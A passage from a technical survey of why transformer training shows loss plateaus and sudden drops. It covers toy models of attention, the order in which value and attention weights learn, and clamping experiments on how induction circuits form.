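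The separate version also waits longer, because its trainable part is a product of three factors, v, k and q. In a model with three equal weights whose product should be 1, if each weight starts at 0.01, the product takes about 98 time units to reach 0.1 and 2 more to reach 0.9. If each starts at 0.001, the wait is about 998 units, and the drop still takes 2. With two weights starting at 0.01, the wait was 3.5 units. Singh and colleagues also used a product of three vectors to model their induction circuit. In linear attention, the wait for a direction is also proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the variance along that direction. A direction with half the variance therefore takes about four times as long to learn from the same start, which is why later plateaus tend to last longer.

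Real attention heads usually have more than one key-query pair. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each head R pairs that share one value weight, and trained on inputs with eight directions. The loss had eight plateaus with R = 1, four clear plateaus with R = 2, and only two with R = 4. The first pair in a head learns slowly until the shared value weight has grown. The other pairs then learn quickly, just as b grows immediately if a is already 1.

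The merged and separate versions reach the same solution and the same loss, so the number of drops depends on how the weights are arranged and not only on how much there is to learn. A model can learn in a single drop several directions that would produce separate drops in another model.

### Value and output weights move first

In each head of the linear-attention model, the value, key and query weights play equivalent roles and grow together. With softmax attention, however, query and key weights close to zero give attention scores close to zero, which softmax turns into nearly equal attention on every position. The head can already pass on an average of the sequence, so the value weights can start learning before the attention map has any structure.

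Chen and Luo (2025) analyzed this in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* for a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes. All weights start as random numbers of size ε. The largest term in the output is the product of the value weights and the two MLP matrices, which is of order ε³. The query and key weights affect the output only through the attention scores, which are of order ε², so these weights contribute a term of order ε⁵. Their gradients are therefore smaller than those of the value and MLP weights by a factor of about 1/ε², which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

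Training then has two stages. In the first, the rows of the value matrix turn until they all point along the same line, in one direction or the other, which Chen and Luo call *condensation*. The line follows the sum of all token vectors in the training data, with those from one class added and those from the other subtracted. At this point the model can use which tokens occur in a sequence, but not their positions. In the second stage, which begins only once the value and MLP weights have nearly settled, the query and key weights start to move noticeably and approach low rank.

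The proof of condensation assumes that certain weights already point in compatible directions, and the analysis of the later stage assumes that the value and MLP weights settle. Chen and Luo support both stages with experiments on synthetic and real data, including models with several layers.

An earlier paper, *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), found a similar order for a different task, in which a one-layer model has to recall a token from its context when the training data also contain noise. All three trainable matrices start at zero. The feed-forward weights first learn to predict the noise, then the value weights learn to copy tokens, while attention is still nearly uniform. The model can learn from zero because the feed-forward matrix is the only trainable factor in its path to the output, so it behaves like the single weight that learned without a plateau.

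Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, followed the process further, for a model trained with cross-entropy loss to predict the next token. In their data, the next token repeats the current one with a fixed probability and is otherwise drawn at random, with one token more likely than the rest. The gradient for the query and key weights is zero at the starting saddle point. The embedding and output weights condense first, along a direction set by the token frequencies. This brings the model to a second saddle point, where it ignores the context and predicts every token at its overall frequency.

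From there, the loss can fall only if attention changes. Near this saddle point, the query and key weights drive each other's growth along a single direction, following the same equations as a and b near zero. Attention first concentrates on the most frequent token, which Chen and colleagues call *focus*. This preference then weakens as the embeddings adjust, which they call *dilution*. The model then stalls at a point where it treats all the rarer tokens alike. Small differences in these tokens' frequencies eventually let the model separate them, and a new cycle begins. Chen and colleagues report the same stages on two collections of real text, WikiText and TinyStories.

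This model has no residual stream, so the current token can influence the prediction only through attention. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream would carry that token directly to the output, and this task would not require attention. The general order may still hold more widely, since it fits the matrix-completion model of Gopalani and colleagues, in which making attention uniform during the plateau left the error unchanged.

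### Plateaus outside the theory

Small starting weights matter in experiments as well as proofs. When Zhang and colleagues increased them, the plateaus became shorter in both versions of linear attention, and at the largest size the loss fell smoothly from the start. Intermediate sizes produced a mix of plateaus and smooth decline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training in practice is often in this middle range, where the theory is only approximate. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* also reports that models learned more slowly when their attention weights started smaller. When these weights started at exactly zero, all heads remained identical and the model never got past the first pattern.

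When Zhang and colleagues added softmax to both linear-attention versions, they again found one drop with merged weights and several with separate ones, although the stretches between drops were slow rather than completely flat. But merged weights don't produce a single drop on every task. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, heads initially compete for the same positions, and learning proceeds in stages even with query and key weights merged. This is probably because the model has to learn several different value matrices along with the positions to attend to, whereas in the regression task each head's value weight was a single number.

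Gradient flow is a more serious restriction, because most transformers are trained with Adam. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a weight with a small but steady gradient still moves at normal speed. With Adam, both weights in the two-weight model without noise would grow at a roughly constant rate, and the long plateau would disappear. Reaching 10% would take about half as long as going from 10% to 90%, and starting closer to zero would make almost no difference.

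Yet the loss on the moving-window sum plateaus even under Adam, so the two-weight model cannot fully explain that plateau. Gradient noise may be part of the cause. If random variation between batches is much larger than the useful part of the gradient, Adam scales its steps to the noise, and the useful part again moves the weights slowly.

A different optimiser can remove the staircase. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that it is about equally large in all directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon on linear attention and finds that all heads learn at the same time instead of one after another. The derivation rewrites the weights in a more convenient form, but simulations without that step gave the same result. The saddle points are still there, since they depend on the loss and not on the optimiser, but training takes a different path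 past them.

Plateaus can also occur far from any saddle point at zero. In the single-neuron calculation by Barak and colleagues, all weights start at 1, yet the gradient contains only a weak signal about the relevant bits, and larger starting weights would not strengthen it.

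## Why attention patterns form slowly

An untrained attention head usually spreads its attention almost evenly over the sequence. If the correct output depends on only one of T tokens, that token has a weight of about 1/T in the head's output, and the other tokens add noise. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the relevant token has a weight of about 0.2%, so the later weights receive only a weak training signal from it. Until those weights can use the token, shifting attention towards it hardly lowers the loss, so the gradient on the attention scores is also tiny.

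In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) built a toy model of this problem simple enough to analyse by hand.

### A task with one relevant token

The input consists of T random vectors with d entries each, and every entry has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The correct output is W*x_T, where x_T is the last vector and W* is a fixed matrix. The model therefore has to learn to attend only to the last vector and to multiply it by W*. Its output is

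y = W · Σ softmax(a)ₜ xₜ

The matrix W acts as the value weights. The scores a are T trainable numbers that are the same for every input, so this model has no queries or keys. It therefore isn't slowed, as an ordinary head is, by small query and key weights multiplying each other.

Almost all of the drop in loss requires both the right attention pattern and the right value weights W. The loss is half the mean squared error, and it equals 0.5 when W is zero. Perfect attention alone does not lower it, because the output is still zero. With uniform attention, the best value weights, W = W*, lower it by only a fraction 1/T, or 0.2% for 512 tokens.

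### Value weights first, then attention

If W starts at zero and all the scores start out equal, two numbers describe the whole course of training:

- w measures how far W has moved in the direction of W*. It starts at 0 and equals √d when W = W*.
- Δa is the attention score of the relevant token minus the score of any other token. It also starts at 0.

The attention on the relevant token is α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa)). Under gradient flow, the two numbers change as follows:

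dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) · [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

The last term in each equation comes from the irrelevant tokens. It slows the growth of w but slightly increases Δa, because moving attention away from those tokens reduces the noise.

At the start, α is 1/T and w grows slowly, at a rate of 1/(√d·T). Δa does not grow yet, because both terms in its equation contain w, which starts at zero. Once w is above zero, attending to the relevant token lowers the loss, so Δa starts to rise. This increases α, which speeds up the growth of w and, in turn, of Δa, so the loss drops suddenly after a slow start.

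After the drop, w falls a little. While attention on the relevant token is below 1, W has to be larger than W* to compensate, and the excess disappears as α approaches 1.

The two equations assume gradient flow on the average loss, and the analysis of the early phase also assumes large T and d. Zucchet and colleagues compared the equations with simulations that used random starting weights and stochastic gradient descent, with T and d both set to 256. The equations still described the loss, w and the attention quite accurately.

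### The length of the wait

Near the start, the equations simplify. With λ = 1/(√d·T) and only the largest terms, they become

dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa) and dΔa/dt = λw

The solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1. For small λt, these are close to λt and (λt)²/2, so w is larger. When w reaches 0.1, Δa is only 0.005.

The time needed to leave the plateau follows in three steps:

1. To the same level of approximation, the loss is ½ − λw(1 + Δa).
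2. Inserting the solution gives ½(1 − λ sinh(2λt)).
3. The loss has fallen by a fraction ε when λ sinh(2λt) = ε.

Solving for t gives the *escape time*:

t = (√d·T/2) · arcsinh(ε·√d·T) ≈ (√d·T/2) · ln(2ε·√d·T)

In their main text, Zucchet and colleagues leave out the 2 inside the logarithm, which makes little difference for long sequences.

The escape time depends only on the product √d·T, so doubling T has the same effect as quadrupling d. Starting from T = 512 and d = 64, either change multiplies the escape time by 2.16 for ε = 0.8. A larger d slows the learning of W because each of the d input directions carries only 1/d of the variance.

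In simulations of the toy model, the time until the loss had fallen by 80% closely followed 1.51 · T^0.99 · d^0.49. In this fit, doubling T multiplies the wait by 1.99, and quadrupling d multiplies it by 1.97. The formula therefore predicts the scaling well but overestimates the wait. For T = 512 and d = 64, it gives about 18,000 time units, while the fit gives about 5,600.

The overestimate arises because attention grows exponentially with Δa, and the linear equations ignore this. While α is small, it is close to e^Δa/T. Keeping the exponential and neglecting the noise gives

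dw/dt = λe^Δa and dΔa/dt = λwe^Δa

Dividing one equation by the other shows that Δa = w²/2. The time until w runs away is then the integral of e^(−w²/2)/λ over all positive w, which equals √(π/2) · √d·T, or about 1.25 · √d·T. For T = 512 and d = 64, this is about 5,100 time units, close to the fit. The same equations show how little is visible before the drop:

| Share of the plateau elapsed | Attention on the relevant token | Fall in the loss so far |
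|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 75% | 0.38% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.76% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 5% | 3% |

Attention on the relevant token almost quadruples during the first 90% of the plateau but stays below 1%. An attention map at that point would look uniform.

Zucchet and colleagues also found a plateau and a sharp drop in ordinary two-layer transformers trained with Adam on a version of this task, although the length of the plateau depended differently on T and d.

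### Learning to translate before learning to attend

The idea that value weights are learned before attention patterns predates this toy model. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* for translation models that combined attention with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one word at a time. They argued that such a model first learns which output words go with which input words, while its attention is still uniform. It can learn this from co-occurrence alone, since "movie" often appears in the translation of sentences that contain "Film". Once the model knows that "Film" translates to "movie", attending to "Film" makes "movie" more probable, so attention receives a useful gradient.

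To test this, Snell and colleagues trained a model whose attention stayed uniform throughout. They then ranked the input words by how likely the model was to produce the correct output word when given each one alone. On a German-English dataset, the word that a normally trained model attended to most was in the top 5% of this ranking in 36% of cases, compared with 7% by chance. A model can therefore learn much of the knowledge that could guide attention while its attention is still uniform, though the agreement is far from complete.

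A second experiment removed that knowledge. The model had to copy its input, which was always the same 40 words in a new order. Every word appeared in every input and output, so co-occurrence could not show which word maps to which. Over 20 seeds, the model learned more slowly and sometimes failed to learn. In a control, each input contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60. When a word was in the input, it was always in the output, while any other given word was there only 66% of the time. With this small statistical difference, the model learned to copy every time.

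This is stronger evidence than a measurement of which part moves first, because the architecture and the copying rule were the same in both cases. But some runs without co-occurrence information succeeded, so knowledge of individual words cannot be the only way attention starts to form. Snell and colleagues describe their account as an approximation. It assumes that information about each word stays at that word's position and that the model can adjust each attention weight freely.

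### Changing the attention map during training

In experiments on the moving-window sum, Gopalani and Hu strengthened or weakened the model's attention to the correct inputs. From a chosen training step onwards, they multiplied this attention by a constant c for every output except the first. The model still had to learn everything else.

With c = 10 from the first step, the model converged faster. The average similarity between its hidden states peaked at about 0.6, compared with 0.95 in normal training, and stayed there only briefly. When the researchers introduced the factor at step 25, 50 or 75 instead, the similarity fell immediately, and repetition in the output decreased soon afterwards. With c = 0.5 or c = 0.2 from the first step, the plateau lasted much longer, and the model kept repeating tokens throughout.

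Multiplying the attention weights increases the correct inputs' share of the head's output and also scales the gradient that reaches the query and key weights through those entries. The experiment therefore shows that the plateau depends on the strength of the correct attention, but it does not distinguish the effect of giving later layers better information from the effect of learning attention itself faster.

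Another set of experiments comes closer to separating them. Gopalani and Hu took parts of a fully trained model, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from random starting weights:

| Frozen at trained values | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Query and key weights, with the embeddings | No significant plateau; similarity between hidden states peaks at about 0.45 |
| All four attention matrices, with the embeddings | No significant plateau, slightly faster still; similarity reaches about 0.15 |
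| MLP | Significant plateau remains |
| Embeddings and the final output layer | Significant plateau remains |

In both experiments with frozen attention weights, the researchers also froze the normalisation before the attention layer. They had to include the embeddings because attention scores depend on them as well as on the query and key weights. The last row shows that trained embeddings cannot account for the improvement without trained attention.

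When training started with only the query weights, key weights and embeddings in place, the model learned the value weights, output weights and MLP from scratch without a significant plateau. Learning to add modulo 17 is therefore not slow once attention selects the right two numbers.

### How both accounts can be true

In the toy model, the value weights move first. In the moving-window sum, supplying the attention map removes the plateau, while a trained MLP doesn't. These findings seem to point to different bottlenecks, but the toy model reproduces both. For T = 512 and d = 64, its equations give the following times until the loss has fallen by 80%:

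- About 50 time units if attention rests entirely on the relevant token from the start and only W has to be learned. The loss falls immediately, without a plateau.
- About 530 time units if W equals W* from the start and only attention has to be learned. The loss is still flat for most of this time and then drops.
- About 5,600 time units if the model has to learn both.

In normal training, W moves first because it is the only part with a gradient at the start. It moves slowly because α, the attention on the relevant token, starts at only 1/T. Starting with perfect attention multiplies the initial gradient on W by T, which removes the plateau. Starting with a perfect W gives attention a gradient, but that gradient is proportional to α, which still has to grow from 1/T.

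Measuring the weights during normal training shows the order in which two parts change, but that order is a poor guide to which part delays the drop in loss. To test how much of the delay depends on one part, researchers can supply that part in its finished form and see how much sooner the drop comes.

The toy model reconciles the findings, but it does not fully explain the moving-window sum. Each of the toy model's outputs depends on one input, and W can learn something useful under uniform attention. In the moving-window sum, knowing only one neighbour barely helps, so there is much less to learn before attention improves. Linear attention also does not start as a uniform average. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention forms slowly on their tasks.

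### Whether softmax is to blame

Softmax can weaken the gradient that reaches the attention scores. If a position has an attention weight of p, a small change in its score changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. With uniform attention over many tokens, every p is small, so little of the gradient reaches the query and key weights.

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, traced a plateau to this effect. They trained vision transformers on images containing two handwritten digits and two items of clothing. The model had to name the item at the top right if the digits matched, and the item at the bottom left if they didn't. The models soon learned to recognise clothing but chose between the two items at random, often for hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). Some still hadn't learned to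 use the digits when training ended after 1,000 epochs.

In a model that failed, linear probes could identify the digits from the hidden states at every layer, but could not identify which item the digits pointed to. The model's early layers gave the digits little attention and spread it evenly. During the plateau, the gradients on the first layer's query and key weights were roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than those on the value weights.

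Hoffmann and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the *temperature*, the number that scores are divided by before softmax. They lowered it from 8 to 1/3, which exaggerates differences between scores and makes attention less uniform. They also tried NormSoftmax, an existing method that divides the scores by their standard deviation when that is smaller than the usual temperature. For comparison, they also rescaled the gradients directly.

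| Change to training | Runs that learned to use the digits | Average epoch of the jump | Runs that learned a harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 |
| Temperature of 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 | 1 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 |

A small gradient is only part of the problem. In the harder version, where the digit and the clothing item in each row swapped places at random, rescaling the gradients did not help. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this is because most of the gradient on the key weights in the standard model came from the clothing, so a larger gradient mainly improved the recognition of clothing.

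The effect also appears in a task without images. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a task with four numbers, in which the first two determine which of the other two to copy. Three of five runs succeeded with ordinary softmax, and all five succeeded with NormSoftmax.

Softmax evidently makes these plateaus longer, since the plateau in Gopalani and Hu's model lengthened when they added it. But softmax cannot be the general cause, because plateaus also occur with linear attention.

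The toy model suggests how much softmax can add. Suppose the model trains its attention weights directly, starting at 1/T each, instead of computing them from scores. At first, w and α then obey

dw/dt = α/√d and dα/dt = w/√d

Apart from the factor 1/√d, these are the equations for two weights that multiply each other near their saddle point. With T = 512 and d = 64, the loss takes about 65 time units to fall by 80%, and the model spends most of that time on a plateau. This time now grows with ln T instead of T. With softmax, Δa changes at a rate proportional to α, so a token that starts with little attention also gains attention slowly.

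In the same model, dividing the scores by a temperature τ multiplies the estimated wait of 1.25 · √d·T by τ, so a lower temperature shortens the wait. We would therefore expect the observed success of a lower temperature even if the underlying problem is the relevant token's small share of the average, with softmax making it worse.

### Proof that the order can matter

These experiments and calculations don't show whether the value weights have to develop first or merely happen to. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves that the order matters for one simple task. The model reads a string of symbols from an alphabet of size d and has to decide whether it contains a particular symbol s, which it must learn from labelled examples. The strings have random lengths with no upper limit, and half of them contain s.

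The transformer has one head and no positional information. Each symbol has one attention score, which stands for the combined query and key weights, and one output weight, which stands for the combined value and output weights. An ideal model attends almost entirely to s wherever it occurs. It gives s an output weight of 2 and every other symbol an output weight of 0. The model then subtracts a fixed 1, so its answer is close to +1 if s is present and −1 if not.

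Han and Ghoshdastidar first prove that training only one of the two parts is not enough. Whatever the fixed part is, the error stays above a constant for at least one target symbol.

Suppose attention is trained first. The model starts with uniform attention and arbitrary output weights, takes one gradient step of any size on the attention scores, and then uses the best possible output weights. For alphabets of at least nine symbols, the error still stays above a constant for some target. The initial output weights do not depend on the target, so the gradient on attention does not reliably indicate which symbol to favour. If those weights are all zero, this gradient is exactly zero.

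Learning succeeds for every target if a step on the output weights comes first:

1. Starting with all weights at zero, the model takes one gradient step on the output weights.
2. It takes one large step on the attention scores.
3. It trains the output weights until the error is as small as desired.

The theorem requires a learning rate above about 25,000 for the attention step when the alphabet has 50 symbols, the target error is 0.01 and the first step uses a learning rate of 20. This requirement may be stricter than necessary, but it is consistent with the attention gradient being weak even after the output weights have begun to separate.

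This is consistent with the experiments in which Gopalani and Hu started with frozen attention weights taken from a trained model. Those weights already picked out the right inputs, whereas in the theorem, attention has to learn which inputs to favour from output weights that contain no information about the target.

The guarantee of success assumes training on the exact average loss, although Han and Ghoshdastidar extend it to a finite number of samples. The negative result on training attention first covers only a single attention step, so it does not rule out training attention for longer before training the output. None of the theorems describes ordinary training, in which all weights change together, or predicts how long a plateau lasts.

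In an experiment with 50 symbols, where attention and output weights trained together, the target's output weight separated from the others first. The target's lead in attention over any other symbol reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. Han and Ghoshdastidar also compared training orders on six tasks, with 50 seeds each. On the task from the theorem, a single attention step followed by output training reached 76% accuracy, while the three-step procedure reached 100%. On a task that required the model to recall which token had followed another earlier in the sequence, the accuracies were 26% and 100%.

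The exception was a task in which a string had to contain two particular symbols. For this task, the researchers used four heads and allowed several attention steps. The output-first procedure reached 93%, training attention alone reached 94%, and training everything together reached 99%. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads and random starting weights, the output weights of some heads may favour a target symbol by chance, which gives their attention a useful gradient from the first step. If so, the order of training may matter less in models with many heads. They propose that attention lagging behind the output weights may help explain abrupt learning, but they have not established this for deeper models.

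## How the parts of an induction circuit form together

In a single attention head, the attention pattern and the value weights slow each other's learning until both have grown. An induction circuit consists of two heads in different layers, and neither reduces the loss much without the other. Singh and colleagues studied how the circuit forms by supplying some of its parts from the start of training and watching the model learn the rest.

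### The circuit on a short sequence

In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the letters stand for images and the digits for their labels. The model should answer 0, because 0 followed A the first time. Singh and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. **Attending to the previous token.** At the position of 0, a head in the first layer attends to the A just before it. At the position of 1, the same head attends to B.
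2. **Copying forward.** The head writes what it found into the residual stream, so the position of 0 now holds both the label 0 and a copy of A.
3. **Routing.** A head in the second layer has to read each ingredient from the right part of the residual stream. At the final A, its query comes from the image itself. Its keys come from the copies that the first layer wrote, and its values from the labels.
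4. **Matching.** The query for A fits the key at the position of 0, which holds a copy of A, and doesn't fit the key at the position of 1, which holds a copy of B. The head therefore attends to 0.
5. **Copying to the output.** The head passes the label 0 on as the model's answer.

The previous-token head performs the first two steps, and the induction head performs the other three. The circuit needs two layers because the final A can't be matched to the label 0 until the first layer has copied A to the label's position. This fits the observation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the one-layer model was the only small attention-only model without a sudden change.

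The model trained by Singh and colleagues plateaued at a loss of ln 2, where it had not yet learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence. A head that attended equally to both labels and copied them to the output would produce this loss. The loss is therefore consistent with a working copy step and no matching, but parts of the matching mechanism may already have started to form.

The plateau solution also uses connections that the finished circuit does not. Before the drop, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output raised the loss. In the finished model, the same cut lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because by then the first layer affected the output through the second layer.

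### Several heads for the same job

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs, and its training loss was computed only on the final label. Singh and colleagues tracked the *induction strength* of each second-layer head, defined as the head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads developed some induction strength, but Head 3 did so first and became the strongest.

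The earlier ablations showed that the finished model can lose almost any one of these heads without harm. To find out whether the model needed them during training, the researchers retrained it from the same starting weights once for each second-layer head, with only that head switched on. Each head alone was enough to reach nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, but the loss dropped later than in the full model. The extra heads evidently speed up learning.

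Head 3 also learned fastest when it trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads race to reduce the loss, and that the fastest becomes the strongest. The rest of the ranking does not fit a simple race. Head 1 ranked second in the full model but was the third slowest when it trained alone, perhaps because Head 3 changes what the other heads have to learn.

In the finished model, the heads' contributions add up. Switching them on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, lowered the loss at every step. The later heads might specialise in what Head 3 gets wrong, but the evidence is mixed. On its own, Head 3 fails on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, and the other heads also tend to do worse than usual on these, which suggests that the sequences are simply hard. Head 5, for example, answers 56% of them correctly, compared with 65% of all sequences. But when the researchers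 gave each head a perfect attention pattern, Head 3 was relatively bad at copying two labels that Heads 1 and 5 copied almost without mistakes.

The first layer has similar redundancy. It contains three previous-token heads, and each of them can support at least one of the strong induction heads, so there are no fixed pairs. The best single pair reached 90% accuracy when the researchers switched off all the other heads but kept the second layer's values from the intact model. The other five first-layer heads turned out to have a different function. Singh and colleagues removed each group's output while keeping either the second layer's attention patterns or its values as they were:

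| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with second-layer attention kept | Accuracy with second-layer values kept |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Removing the previous-token heads does almost no damage if the second layer still attends to the right place, so these heads contribute by guiding its attention. The other five heads affect what the second layer copies from there. In this model, copying the label to the output involves both layers.

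### Supplying parts during training

Singh and colleagues clamp a step by fixing its activations at the correct values. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had already used a related intervention. According to Barez and colleagues, it built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation, which allowed the circuit to form within a single layer.

Copying weights from a finished model gives misleading results, though it seems simpler than fixing activations. Singh and colleagues trained a second layer on top of a finished first layer, taken either from a run with the same initial weights or from runs with different ones. All these first layers worked, but the second layer learned much faster with the one from the same initial weights. Each run's first layer writes the copied token information into a different part of the residual stream, so a second layer paired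 with a first layer from a different run must also learn which part to read. Fixing the activations avoids this dependence on a particular finished model.

The experiments follow the logic of a toy model with three vectors, a, b and c, whose combined product has to match a target:

L = ½ Σ (aᵢ\*bⱼ\*cₖ\* − aᵢbⱼcₖ)²

The sum runs over all combinations of entries, and the stars mark the target values. Singh and colleagues prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point. A small step of size ε in the best direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε³. With two vectors, the decrease is proportional to ε², which is much larger when ε is small, so two vectors leave their saddle point sooner.

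A model with three single-number weights, a, b and c, shows the effect of clamping. If each weight starts at 0.01 and the target for their product is 1, the product takes about 98 time units to reach 10% of the target. Clamping c at 1 leaves the two-weight model, which takes about 3.5 units. Clamping b as well leaves a single weight, which takes about 0.1 units. Its loss has no plateau and follows an exponential curve, falling steeply from the start and then levelling off. If part of a model learns along such a curve when everything else is in place, it contains no further components that learn slowly until others have formed. We can test for this in the transformer by clamping more components until the plateau disappears.

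Singh and colleagues applied the test with Head 3 as the only active second-layer head.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| A perfect previous-token attention pattern | Everything except step 1 | Plateau and drop with a similar profile |
| All of the first layer's work | Routing, matching and copying to the output | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
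| The whole match operation | Copying to the output | Smooth exponential fall |
| Copying to the output | The whole match operation | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's work and copying to the output | Matching in the second layer | Close to exponential |

Supplying the previous-token pattern to one or several first-layer heads shifted the drop only slightly, which is surprising because many researchers use that pattern as a sign that an induction circuit is forming. Supplying it to all eight heads slowed learning severely, probably because it left none free to help with copying.

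The researchers clamped the whole first layer by running the model twice on each sequence. In the first run, the second layer computed its attention from the sequence A A 0 B A, in which each middle position holds the item that came before it in the original sequence. In the second run, it received the original sequence and used the attention patterns from the first run. This makes the task slightly easier than in a real model, where the label and the copied image share one residual stream. The loss still dropped suddenly, so the second layer must contain parts whose learning depends on each other.

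From these curves, Singh and colleagues infer three interacting subcircuits:

- **Subcircuit A** attends to the previous token and copies it forward (steps 1 and 2).
- **Subcircuit B** matches the query to the right key in the second layer (step 4 and the routing of queries and keys).
- **Subcircuit C** copies the label to the output (step 5 and the routing of values).

The evidence is most direct for C, whose curve is clearly exponential, and somewhat less clear for B. None of the runs in the table trained A with both B and C supplied, so A's place in the list depends on how much the curve changed when the researchers supplied A. The main results on the subcircuits held for five different sets of initial weights.

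Earlier work had often proposed A and B, so the new finding is that C, the copying step, matters. Singh and colleagues also tested how accurate the matching must be for the model to learn C smoothly. They clamped one head to attend partly to the correct label and partly to the wrong one, and let the other heads learn freely. As they increased the clamped head's preference for the correct label, the loss curve gradually changed from a plateau and drop to an exponential curve. The model can start learning to copy even when the matching is far from perfect.

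In the same experiment, the loss also fell exponentially when the head attended *only* to the wrong label. The model copied both labels and then subtracted the wrong one. A working solution can therefore use an attention pattern that looks like the reverse of an induction head, although this solution did not arise by itself when there were more than two labels.

### Why progress measures miss the difference

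Without clamping, a researcher could save checkpoints from an ordinary run and test each part at each checkpoint. In the three-number model, one such progress measure for a is the loss that would remain if b and c were correct, ½(1 − a)². Unlike clamping, this measure doesn't fully isolate a, because during ordinary training the speed of a is proportional to bc, and b and c are both still tiny. After 90 of the 98 time units, a has reached only 0.1, and the measure has fallen from 0.49 to 0.41. Most of the remaining fall comes within the next 10 units. The measure therefore has its own plateau and drop, even though a would rise immediately if b and c were correct throughout.

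Singh and colleagues found the same in the transformer. They took checkpoints from ordinary training, gave each one a perfect second-layer attention pattern, and measured the loss. This correctly showed that copying was further along than the rest of the circuit. However, copying still seemed to improve suddenly, and only clamping showed that it can be learned smoothly.

A progress measure tracks how far a part has developed in an actual run, so it can be used to date when the part forms. Clamping shows how the part would develop if the others did not delay it. Clamping takes about three times as much compute per iteration as evaluating checkpoints, but clamped runs usually need far fewer iterations.

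### More classes and more labels

Adding image classes or labels delays the drop, and the two changes have similar effects on the loss curve. Singh and colleagues separated these effects by training B and C individually, clamping the other two subcircuits each time.

Adding classes slowed only matching, and adding labels slowed only copying. This makes sense, because a model that sees more kinds of image has to compare them more precisely, and a model with more labels has more outputs to get right. When the researchers supplied only the first layer, so that matching and copying had to develop together, both changes caused a delay and the distinction disappeared.

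The effect of labels was less consistent than the effect of classes. With some initial weights, the full model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Still, the experiment shows that we can't tell from a later drop which part of the circuit caused the delay. If a drop moves from step 100,000 to step 150,000, one part may have taken longer while another learned at its usual speed.

### What rises before the transition

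Reddy (2024) used progress measures to study a similar task in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*. The model had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP that chose among 32 labels. Each sequence had eight labelled items and a ninth to classify. Depending on the training data, the model could memorise each class's label or learn to look the answer up in the sequence. For the measurements described here, Reddy included many sequences with new classes and randomly assigned labels, which require looking the answer up.

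Accuracy on those sequences first rose slowly and then jumped. Reddy proposed that in the slow phase the model learns to pick one of the eight labels in the sequence at random, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8, or from about 3% to 12.5%. Four measures tested this:

- the attention that each token pays to the one before it, in the first layer
- the attention that the final item pays to the correct label, in the second layer
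- the total attention that the final item pays to all labels in the sequence
- the probability that the model answers with any label from the sequence

The last two rose during the slow phase, in line with the proposal. The first two, which correspond to the two halves of the induction circuit, appeared right at the jump. Both attention maps looked unstructured before the jump. The curves were very similar across six seeds.

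Reddy tested whether the model must learn to attend to labels in general before it can find the correct one. The test used a simplified model in which three numbers set the attention patterns: one for attention to the previous token, one for matching, and one for attention to labels in general. When the third number was fixed at zero throughout training, the other two grew as before and the jump still occurred. General attention to labels therefore reliably appears before the circuit in this task but does not cause it.

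Singh and colleagues describe Reddy's approach as correlational, which is fair for the four measures. But Reddy also fixed a number at zero throughout training, which is an intervention much like clamping, though only in a simplified model.

Reddy attributes the jump to the model learning three nested *logits* in sequence. Logits are the scores that go into a softmax. The first layer's attention determines how clearly each label carries a trace of its item. The second layer's attention scores depend on that trace, and the scores for the final answer depend in turn on the second layer's attention. The toy model of Singh and colleagues multiplies its three parts, while Reddy's account places one softmax inside another. In both, a weak part reduces the gradient that reaches the others.

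### From thousands of weights to three

Reddy chose the three numbers by hand. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a similar description from the training process itself. In their task, the model receives N pairs of items and labels, all random vectors, followed by one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. The model has two attention layers with one head each. Each layer stores its output separately from its input instead of adding the two, so the parts of the residual stream can't interfere with each other.

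With vectors of 32 entries, this model has 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. The argument uses symmetry:

1. The data have no preferred direction. Rotating all items and labels together gives an equally likely data set.
2. The average gradient must therefore stay the same under any such rotation.
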